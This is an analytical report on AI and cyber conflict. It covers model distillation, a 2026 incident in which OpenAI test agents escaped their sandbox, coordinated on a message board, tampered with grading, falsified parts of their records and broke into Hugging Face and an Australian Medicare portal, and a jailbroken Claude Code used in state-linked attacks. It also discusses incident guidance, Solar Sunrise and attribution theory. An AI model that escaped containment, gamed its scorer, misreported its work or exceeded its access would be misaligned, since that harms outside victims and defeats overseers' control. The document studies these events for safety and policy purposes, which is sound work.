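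These are accusations by one side in a commercial and political rivalry. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Even if the companies copied everything the advisory describes, that wouldn't show how good their models would have been without the copying. Large models learn from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so billions of tokens from a rival are a small share of their training data, though probably a very valuable one.

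Distillation gives the copier less than theft does. It transfers abilities that show up in the answers, such as a way of reasoning through a maths problem. The copier still needs a good model and plenty of computing power of its own. Outsiders can't distill a model that the developer never lets them use, such as Agent-2. The developer's monitoring and filters don't come with the copy, and the original model's refusals carry over only if the copier trains on them.

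Hidden misalignment is also less likely to carry over to a model trained on another model's answers than to a stolen copy, which has the same weights and therefore the same hidden traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to like owls too. They found that misalignment could spread in the same way, but the effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points. If a Chinese company trained its own base model on Claude's answers, that model would therefore probably not pick up hidden traits this way, though it could still learn bad behaviour visible in the answers.

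*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's system that let researchers move records of one model's reasoning to another model. Such records could make it easier and cheaper to copy a model's abilities through distillation.

Some of the defences could interfere with safety research. Help Net Security lists round-the-clock use among the warning signs, and the agencies suggest that developers quietly send suspicious customers to weaker models or vary their answers. An outside researcher who runs automated alignment experiments overnight may look much like a copier. If the developer switched models without telling her, her results would describe the wrong model. The agencies recommend informing safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes, but a developer can only do that if it knows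 who they are.

### How far behind the freely available models are

Several of the companies in the advisory publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain them. A government that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, but a company that distils one and publishes the result gives a weaker version to everybody, including criminals. For some kinds of misuse, this weaker version may be more dangerous than the stolen model.

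Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average (*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, 2025). If that lag held for a particular dangerous ability, a company could keep it from criminals for only about three months, however good its security was. A thief who published the company's weights would therefore bring the danger forward by about three months at most.

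The lag is an average over general tests, though, and could be longer for a specific skill such as designing a pathogen. It is also measured from a model's release, and companies keep some of their most capable models private for months. If someone stole one of those models and published it, the danger would come earlier by those months as well as by the lag.

The lag also limits how much time a cautious company can gain for alignment research by pausing. If it pauses at a level where its model is safe under its own safeguards, similar models will soon be available to people who have none of those safeguards. The company can still use its model for research after that, but those other models will already pose a danger of misuse.

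## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents carried out the whole attack over a weekend, in many thousands of small steps, and obtained several credentials. The company didn't know which model the agents ran on or who was behind them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

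While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to. This was a misalignment failure, because the agents used means that OpenAI never intended. To Hugging Face, it looked like an attack by an unknown enemy.

### From the first recovered action to OpenAI's announcement

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI names two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it already sold to the public, and an internal research model that it never meant to release. The internal model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. Both models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to find and exploit software flaws. The table combines OpenAI's dates with those in a later reconstruction by Hugging Face.

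| Date (July 2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents in OpenAI's test start exchanging messages and reach the internet |
| 9 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered (02:28 UTC) |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them with other agents |
| 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access and copy private data |
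| 13 | Last recovered action (14:14 UTC) |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing the attacker |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

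The agents probably got into Hugging Face's infrastructure on 11 July, the start of the 11–13 July period that OpenAI gives for the compromise. Hugging Face says they spent roughly two and a half days inside, and counting back that long from the last recovered action gives the early hours of 11 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions starts on 9 July, which Fortune (2026) gives as the start of the attack, but the first two days of actions were probably preparation.

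In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level control over several clusters of its computers.

The two companies found the connection partly by luck. The alert of 19 July was about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems, a problem unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

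Hugging Face had a server name that pointed to OpenAI, and it might have followed that clue to the right answer in time. But the name didn't show who was using the server. A criminal could have broken into OpenAI first and attacked from there. Ruling that out required OpenAI's own records, and OpenAI had no reason to search them for Hugging Face until the alert.

### The missed warnings

Agents had been getting around OpenAI's controls since May. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't get a data file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May some agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

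On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Late on 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the internal service that carried their messages. Responders investigated the outage the next day and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service.

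OpenAI then took that copy of the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

The monitoring worked on 27 June and 5 July, but people misjudged the alerts, so more monitoring wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' communication at the time, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The responders seem to have treated the July outage mainly as a security flaw in one piece of software. They fixed the flaws the agents had found, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for new ones. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the first message board was open, so the model may have learned that asking other agents for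 help works.

### Why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI invited METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the board.

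The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into its target. But some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to use couldn't be exploited.

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't think this was enough, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned".

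Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to fool the scorer. One agent coordinated the effort and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to swap their targets for easier ones, and others tried to alter the records of their work or tamper with the grading. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and Wijk and colleagues think its main purpose was to learn how the scorer was built.

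Hugging Face instead believed that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues' interpretation is more convincing, because the agents could already produce the flags and had little need for an answer key. But Hugging Face's guess was reasonable given its evidence. It could see what the agents took, including private test data, whereas Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning in which the agents planned the attack.

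As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were guarding against. The flags the agents worked out on the first evening would have been accepted, and they broke into another company because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test. That mistake doesn't fully explain the attack, since agents joined in after recognising that it was outside the scope of their task.

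### Limited damage in an unusual test

The attack did little lasting harm. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, but the agents reached production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the 17,600 actions failed. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever the agent sent a cloud command that could have destroyed something, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

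The test conditions were also far from ordinary use. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that it puts on its public products to measure the models' full hacking ability. It says those safeguards would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Just Security points out that OpenAI had tried to contain the models in a sandbox to prevent an escape. The breach is therefore poor evidence of how often a commercial agent would attack a stranger, but better evidence about testing, when developers first find out what a new model can do, often with the safeguards off.

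Most of what anyone knows about the agents comes directly or indirectly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises. OpenAI set the questions and dates they covered and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted anything important that it removed. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had around 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the record themselves.

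Hugging Face's evidence is an independent check on what the agents did to its systems, but nothing similar exists for OpenAI's account of the May warnings, which fell outside Wijk and colleagues' remit. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

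### If the victim had been a foreign ministry or a power grid

Hugging Face reacted calmly. It repaired its systems, published what it knew and accused nobody. It had no hostile governments to suspect and no way to retaliate.

Suppose the agents had instead broken into the foreign ministry of a country on bad terms with the United States. The ministry's investigators would find stolen credentials, copied files and an attempt to get into its internal messages. They might also find the name of a server at a leading American AI company. The obvious conclusion would be that the United States was spying on them.

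If the ministry had asked OpenAI about the breach on 17 July, OpenAI would probably have denied involvement in good faith. Three days later it would have had to change its story and say that its models had broken into the ministry while trying to cheat on a test. Roughly this did happen at Hugging Face, but a suspicious government could easily take it for a cover story. The proof would be in transcripts on OpenAI's servers. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, Wijk and colleagues did not publish their findings until 26 August, more than five weeks after the company's announcement. An American company would be much less willing to open its records to a hostile government's investigators.

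In quiet times the ministry probably wouldn't do anything drastic. Governments spy on one another constantly, and they usually answer with protests and expulsions.

A power grid is a harder case, because an intruder who can read a grid's control systems may also be able to shut them down. The simulated commands that reassured Carreira would alarm an engineer at a power company, to whom a log full of destructive commands, tried out but not executed, would look like a rehearsal for sabotage. The operator would have to decide within hours, long before it knew who the intruder was, whether to disconnect parts of its network, which could itself cause outages. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a workshop on AI incidents run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, warned that agent failures may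 develop faster than human responders can react.

Governments might cope better than this suggests, because they have intelligence agencies that Hugging Face lacks and are used to intrusions they can't explain. It can take months to establish who carried out a cyberattack. Here it took only four days from disclosure, because the company responsible came forward. A delay in identifying the attacker would be most dangerous during a crisis, when a government already expects an attack and suspects someone in particular.

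In the worked example of triggering, a criminal's cyberattack raised the chance of a crisis between states. The Hugging Face breach is evidence that a misaligned model could start the same chain of events with no criminal involved. No crisis followed the breach, so it doesn't help estimate how likely one would be.

### The Medicare portal

The systems OpenAI's agents reached that summer included the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agents got access on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

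TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the delay at 84 days. At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, which was a failure of detection. At least ten passed after it knew, while it investigated and then told the victim, and a company can shorten that part of the delay without new technology.

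If Services Australia had noticed the intruder in June, it could have gone most of the winter without an explanation, as Hugging Face did for a few days. It would also have had less and less evidence, because organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to the Mitiga co-founder. An agency with that policy would have had six days after the notification to save the records of 18 June. Without them, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agents had done.

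Australia is a close ally of the United States and has good reason to believe an American company that says it made a mistake. A rival government that got the same message twelve weeks late would want to know why it took so long.

### The "control incident" category

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance for cases like these. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" or "SI", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance is for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

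The guidance introduces the "SI control incident". As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definition, an incident belongs in this category if

- one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and
- those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or to keep humans in charge.

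An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The July breach was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. A control incident is one in which an AI system is the source, while the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident can be an AI system or any other computer.

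The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices, several of which bear directly on what OpenAI did in June and July. They advise operators to shut down the agents involved in an incident, pause similar ones and check whether those have done the same thing. Before restarting anything, operators should verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk.

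If OpenAI had followed these practices on 27 June, it would have stopped the test instead of letting it run, and senior leaders would have had to approve the restart on 7 July. That might have prevented the attack, but it might not have been enough. The agents escaped in July through a different flaw from the ones OpenAI had just fixed, so replaying the earlier incident could have failed to reveal it.

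Even if following the guidance had not prevented the attack, it would have shortened the period of uncertainty, mainly through better monitoring. The agencies want operators to watch agents' reasoning and actions in real time. The agents discussed their target openly on the message board, so a working monitor could have identified Hugging Face as the target on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI's staff did. The guidance on notifying victims would have made no difference, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection.

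In the Medicare case, notification matters more. The same monitoring might have saved most of the weeks before August, and a company that took the guidance seriously would have told Australia soon after finding out. But the guidance is voluntary, so a company doesn't have to follow it. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If a similar rule had covered foreign victims, Australia would have heard by 3 September at the latest, a week or more before it did.

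The Mitiga co-founder objects that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and left out the organisations that get hurt, none of which was training or testing such an agent when it was hit. The category "control incident" has the same limitation. Hugging Face couldn't have called the intrusion a control incident on 16 July, because it would have had to know that nobody had ordered it, which only the agent's operator can find out by investigating.

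*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an op-ed in Eurasia Review, proposes a standard record of such incidents and near-misses that countries could share. Each record would describe the agent's instructions, the limit it crossed, the evidence and the effects on outsiders, and would separate the agent's observed behaviour from guesses about its intentions. With such a record of the events of 5 July, an investigator at Hugging Face who came across the name of an OpenAI server would have had an explanation to test. It is less certain that OpenAI would have shared the record with a foreign ministry, since doing so would also have revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's own security.

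The new category could also make attribution harder. A government caught hacking a rival can now say that an AI agent did it during a test, and the July breach makes that claim plausible. The rival would need the agent's transcripts to check the claim, and transcripts supplied by the accused government are weak evidence unless someone independent can verify them.

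## Solar Sunrise, 1998: a cyberattack first suspected to come from Iraq

In February 1998 the US military found intruders in its networks while it was preparing for a possible attack on Iraq. Unlike Hugging Face, it had a hostile government to suspect and the means to retaliate. Many officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders turned out to be teenagers. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. The government has since declassified many of its papers on the case, which show what officials thought before they knew who the intruders were.

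### The case against Iraq

Iraq expelled American weapons inspectors in October 1997 and declared three sites off-limits in January 1998. By 6 February an American attack seemed imminent, according to the National Security Archive (2023), which publishes declassified records. The United States was sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the region.

The intrusions had begun on 1 February. The intruders used a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system to take control of servers, planted programs that gathered data, and came back later to collect it. Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure, told the Senate in *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment* (1999) that the intruders had got into more than 500 government and private computer systems, including at least 200 unclassified military ones.

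The suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, though the evidence was circumstantial. Some of the traffic came through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of Iraq's few gateways to the internet. The intruders also seemed to be working systematically through networks that the military needed for a war. The networks were unclassified, but George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the Senate that their logistics, administration and accounting data were central to deploying forces.

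| Date (1998) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The intrusions begin |
| 3 February | An Air Force computer emergency team alerts the FBI |
| After about a week | Pentagon officials decide that the intruders are probably hackers, but aren't sure |
| 18 February | The FBI tells its field offices that the scale and timing have caused major concern at the Pentagon |
| 25 February | Agents search two homes in California, and two boys confess |
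| 14 March | American investigators fly to Israel |
| 18 March | Israeli police arrest a teenager known as "The Analyzer", who had guided the boys |

Most of the later dates come from a memo by FBI director Freeh (1998), *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC*. Investigators had the confessions 22 days after the first alert, and the arrest in Israel followed three weeks later.

Officials doubted the Iraqi theory much sooner than that. In *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), Deputy Defence Secretary John Hamre recalls becoming convinced after about a week that the intruders were probably hackers, but adds that "we didn't know for sure because there was an overseas element". The FBI's memo of 18 February, *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998), shows that the worry persisted for at least another week. A government can therefore favour the right explanation well before it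 can rule out the dangerous one.

### Why the United States did not retaliate

The intruders did little harm. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998), Hamre told reporters on the day of the searches that nobody had got into classified systems, that he knew of no permanent damage, and that there was no evidence of a link to Iraq. In the Department of Defense's 1999 presentation *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, officers told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the worst case had been a coordinated strategic attack linked to events in the Gulf. They said terrorists or criminals were another possibility, but no intelligence supported this. They thought hackers were the most likely explanation, partly because the intrusions resembled a hackers' game and nobody had used the access to cause damage.

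The Pentagon could also do a lot without knowing who the intruders were. It put staff on 24-hour shifts, set up a crisis team, repaired vulnerable computers and watched the network more closely. None of this would have hurt Iraq if it was innocent.

Legal procedure also slowed the investigation. Vatis explained in *National Infrastructure Protection* (1998) that investigators normally know at first only that somebody has broken in, and that law enforcement has the authority to find out who did it. The military can respond later if the facts call for it. In this case, investigators needed a court order to intercept data and a warrant to search the boys' homes. The officers who briefed the Joint Chiefs complained that legal restrictions had hindered the search for the intruders. But the same rules gave the case to people whose job was to collect evidence, which probably made a hasty military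 response less likely.

The FBI kept the investigation secret from early on, although a technical publication printed a fairly detailed report on 13 February. The secrecy probably reduced the pressure to respond quickly, since the briefing for the Joint Chiefs warned that this pressure increases when an incident is highly visible.

Luck also helped. On 23 February, two days before the boys confessed, UN secretary-general Kofi Annan reached an agreement with Iraq on inspections, and the expected strikes did not happen. Without the agreement, American commanders might have gone to war while still unsure whether Iraq was inside their logistics systems.

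It is unclear how close the United States came to acting on its suspicion. Citing two later accounts, the game theorists Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky write in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, the source of some of the traffic. The official accounts described here mention neither a strike team nor any proposal to retaliate, so I treat the story as unconfirmed.

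### How a crisis changes the meaning of a clue

In Frontline's interview *John Hamre* (2003), Hamre said that the wider political situation is an important sign of whether a country is under attack. That is reasonable, since a government on the brink of war has more reason to hack its enemy, but the same reasoning misled people into suspecting Iraq in 1998.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference the political situation makes. It gives the probability that a suspect is guilty after a new clue:

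P(guilty | clue) = P(guilty) × P(clue | guilty) ÷ P(clue)

Suppose that officials in a crisis think there is a 30% chance that Iraq is behind an intrusion and a 70% chance that it is hackers. (These numbers are invented.) They then find that the traffic came through a provider in the Gulf. They would expect this 60% of the time if Iraq did it and 10% of the time if hackers did. The probability that Iraq is guilty rises to

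(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

In a quiet year, the same officials might have started with a 5% chance that Iraq was behind the attack. The same clue would have raised that to only 24%.

Suppose a week passes and the intruders do no damage, though they could have done a lot. Officials would expect such restraint 10% of the time from Iraq and 60% of the time from hackers. If the two clues are independent once we know the culprit, the probability that Iraq is guilty falls from 72% back to 30%. A government that retaliates when it is 70% sure would attack Iraq if it decided in the first week, but not if it waited until the second.

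An intruder can also control some of the clues. Anyone who wanted the United States to blame Iraq could have routed traffic through the Gulf, so a clue that is easy to fake should change the estimate less.

### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

A government that never retaliates without proof avoids hitting the wrong country, but may encourage attacks. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks, in a case known as Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of American retaliation to the difficulty of identifying the attackers.

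Baliga and colleagues model this dilemma as a game between one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender sees only a signal of what happened, which stands for everything its investigators know, such as the servers the attack came from and the style of the code. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

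An attacker gains from attacking but loses 1 if the defender retaliates. The defender loses from being attacked, but recovers y if it retaliates against the guilty party. If it retaliates against an innocent party, its payoff is y − 1, which is a loss. The defender should therefore retaliate against a suspect only when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it must be more than 75% sure.

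The defender can make three kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | What happens | Example from Baliga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attack | The defender sees nothing unusual, though someone attacked | Iran spent more than a year blaming faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage for damage done by the Stuxnet worm |
| False alarm | The defender thinks someone attacked, but nobody did | In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported Russian hackers who were really testers hired by the party in Michigan |
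| Wrong culprit | The defender detects an attack but suspects somebody innocent | Solar Sunrise |

The main result is that attackers make one another bolder, even if they are unconnected. Suppose that countries A and B are equally likely to attack, and that an attack looks like B's work 60% of the time when B is responsible and 30% of the time when A is. A defender that sees such an attack is 67% sure that B is guilty (60 ÷ 90). If A starts attacking twice as often, the same evidence makes the defender only 50% sure (60 ÷ 120). A defender that needs to be 60% sure will no longer retaliate against B, so B has more reason to attack. More attacks by B would in turn make A look less suspicious.

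This escalation doesn't go on forever, because suspicion depends on how often each country attacks compared with the others. If A and B both double their attacks, each looks about as guilty as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the game has only one equilibrium, but it involves more attacks in total than if A had stayed peaceful.

They apply the same logic to false-flag attacks. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. In the model, the attackers most worth imitating are the aggressive ones and those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute.

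The result is also relevant to accidents like the Hugging Face breach. The threat of retaliation could not have deterred OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing, so a threat could at most have made the company run its tests more carefully. If such accidents become common, they will have the same effect as another aggressive attacker. Any given intrusion will be a little less likely to come from a government, so governments will be able to hack each other with a little less risk of retaliation.

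### How better detection can make things worse

Catching more attacks can make a country worse at deterring them. Baliga and colleagues give an example with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the other two-thirds look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. Israel attacks on 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76% likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certain to be Saudi. Iran retaliates in either case, which keeps both countries from attacking more often.

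Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but mistakes them for Saudi ones. Even before anyone changes their behaviour, an attack that looks Saudi is only 38% likely to be Saudi. Iran stops retaliating after such attacks, so Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, and the chance that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli falls to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after those too, so Israel also attacks whenever it can, and Iran deters no attacks even though it detects more than before.

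More certainty can backfire too. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in some North Korean attacks. Finding the code makes the United States sure that North Korea is responsible, but if an attack comes from North Korean servers and the code isn't found, the United States is less sure than it would have been before. In the paper's example, North Korea's best response is to attack on a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

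In the model, reducing false alarms always helps the defender. Catching more attacks also always helps if the defender correctly identifies who launched the additional ones, or if catching them doesn't affect how well it can tell attackers apart. The defender also gains if attacks that it would have detected but couldn't confidently attribute go unnoticed instead. Baliga and colleagues apply this last point to Solar Sunrise, concluding that if the mistake made the United States unwilling to respond to real attacks by Iraq, it would have been better off never noticing the teenagers.

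I think that conclusion is right about deterrence but wrong as general advice. The Pentagon discovered a serious flaw in its servers because it noticed the teenagers, and it fixed the flaw. The model leaves out this benefit because its defender can only retaliate or do nothing.

A government that can commit itself in advance should retaliate more after some kinds of attack, but may do best to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* warns that retaliating after every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and could escalate into a catastrophic conflict. The model can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because its game ends when the defender retaliates, while a real country that suffers an undeserved attack may strike back.

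### How people respond to cyberattacks

Most research on the question finds that people respond to cyberattacks with restraint. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) ran survey experiments with the American public. Respondents read about attacks on the United States that differed in method but had comparable effects. They were much less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack, even when they thought it had done as much harm as a conventional one.

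Members of the public don't make these decisions, and answering a survey is not much like living through an attack. *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017), Schneider's study of wargames at the US Naval War College, partly addresses this problem because the players were experts and officials. In six games between 2011 and 2016, they were reluctant to launch cyberattacks before conventional fighting had started, for fear of escalation. They also seldom escalated in response to cyberattacks against them. But six games is a small sample, and players know that their mistakes won't kill anyone.

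The historical record supports this. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20, mostly at a low level. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that these had tended to give states a way to compete without military force.

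Baliga and colleagues note that the Obama administration claimed a right to respond to cyberattacks by "all necessary means", and that the Trump administration declared in 2018 that it might respond with nuclear weapons. They also describe Israel's 2019 bombing of a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, which was apparently the first direct military response to a cyber threat. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire.

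The record may make cyberattacks look safer than they are, because states choose which attacks to launch. A government that fears war will avoid attacks likely to provoke one, so the 272 operations reflect the attackers' caution as well as the victims' restraint. A teenager or an AI agent in a badly contained test does not consider the risk of war when choosing targets.

### Acton on nuclear command systems

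James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes one way the usual restraint might fail. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he points out that many systems for commanding nuclear forces also serve conventional ones. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect a nuclear attack and also help defend against conventional missiles. An enemy might attack the satellites to win a conventional war, and the United States might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike.

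In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), Acton argues that hacking adds three new ways for a country to conclude wrongly that somebody is attacking its nuclear forces:

- It may mistake spying for sabotage, as the operator of a power grid might.
- Malicious software meant for a conventional system may spread by accident to a nuclear one.
- It may blame its nuclear-armed opponent for something a third party did.

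The last of these resembles Solar Sunrise, but with a different suspect. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1998, and the teenagers had broken into logistics and accounting systems. If, during a confrontation with Russia, they had got into a network that carried nuclear orders, a week of not knowing who was responsible would have been far more dangerous. The lack of damage would also have been less reassuring, because an enemy planning a first strike would want to hide its access until the last moment.

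This argument is hypothetical, since no cyber intrusion is known to have led to nuclear use. The closest thing to a test is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. They had 580 players handle a crisis between nuclear-armed states, and varied whether a team could hack the other side's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Players who feared their system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, which counts against the simplest version of Acton's worry.

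But to keep a cyberattack from stopping their response, some teams delegated launch authority in advance or automated it, which makes an accidental launch more likely. Teams that had a way into the enemy's system also became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces, which could provoke the enemy into launching.

### When the restraint might not hold

Officials were able to hold back in 1998 largely because they had time. They spent the first week establishing that the intruders weren't doing damage and the next two finding them. A government that expects missiles within minutes can't wait that long, and neither can an automated system that responds without human approval.

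It also depended on the intruders being harmless. The lack of damage pointed to hackers, and that clue would have been missing if the intruders had stopped supplies from reaching troops in the Gulf or cut power to a hospital. Public anger would probably have been greater too. The surveys suggest that people tolerate even harmful cyberattacks better than conventional ones, but almost none of the real cases killed anyone, so there is little evidence about how a government would react to mass deaths.

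Solar Sunrise was also a single case, and dealing with its three teenage hackers took a crisis team, round-the-clock shifts and several agencies. If AI agents caused several such cases in the same month, investigators would reach some of them late, and officials might take the coincidence as evidence of a coordinated attack.

The earlier worked example assumed that a large cyberattack raises the chance of a crisis between states by ten percentage points, which is probably too high for ordinary years. Suppose instead that an attack adds one point in nine months out of ten, when relations are calm, and 20 points in the tenth, when two countries are close to war. The average increase is 2.9 points. An AI company that used this average every month would overestimate the danger most of the time and underestimate it by a factor of about seven when war was close. The total risk from its model could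 therefore pass a limit because of a dispute over weapons inspectors, even if the model and its safeguards had not changed.

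## AI-run attacks on Taiwan and other targets, and who was blamed

Investigators in the Solar Sunrise case were looking for people who typed their own commands. By late 2025, some attackers were using AI agents to do most of that work, which changed both the evidence an attack leaves and who holds it. China was suspected in two well-documented cases. Anthropic publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the first, while Taiwan, the victim of the second, did not publicly blame anyone.

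### How Anthropic caught GTG-1002

Anthropic disclosed the first operation in November 2025 and called the group behind it GTG-1002. According to Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), the group jailbroke Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it against 30 companies and government agencies around the world. Rob T. Lee's account of a congressional hearing on the case, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, describes about 30 American targets.

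Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations by itself while people chose the targets, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026). SecDev's *The New Attack Surface* adds that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign to authorise major escalations. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, a rate Just Security calls impossible for human operators.

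The percentage is a poor measure of how much the people mattered. Choosing to attack a ministry instead of a bank is one step among thousands, but it determines who gets hurt and is one of the better clues to who is giving the orders.

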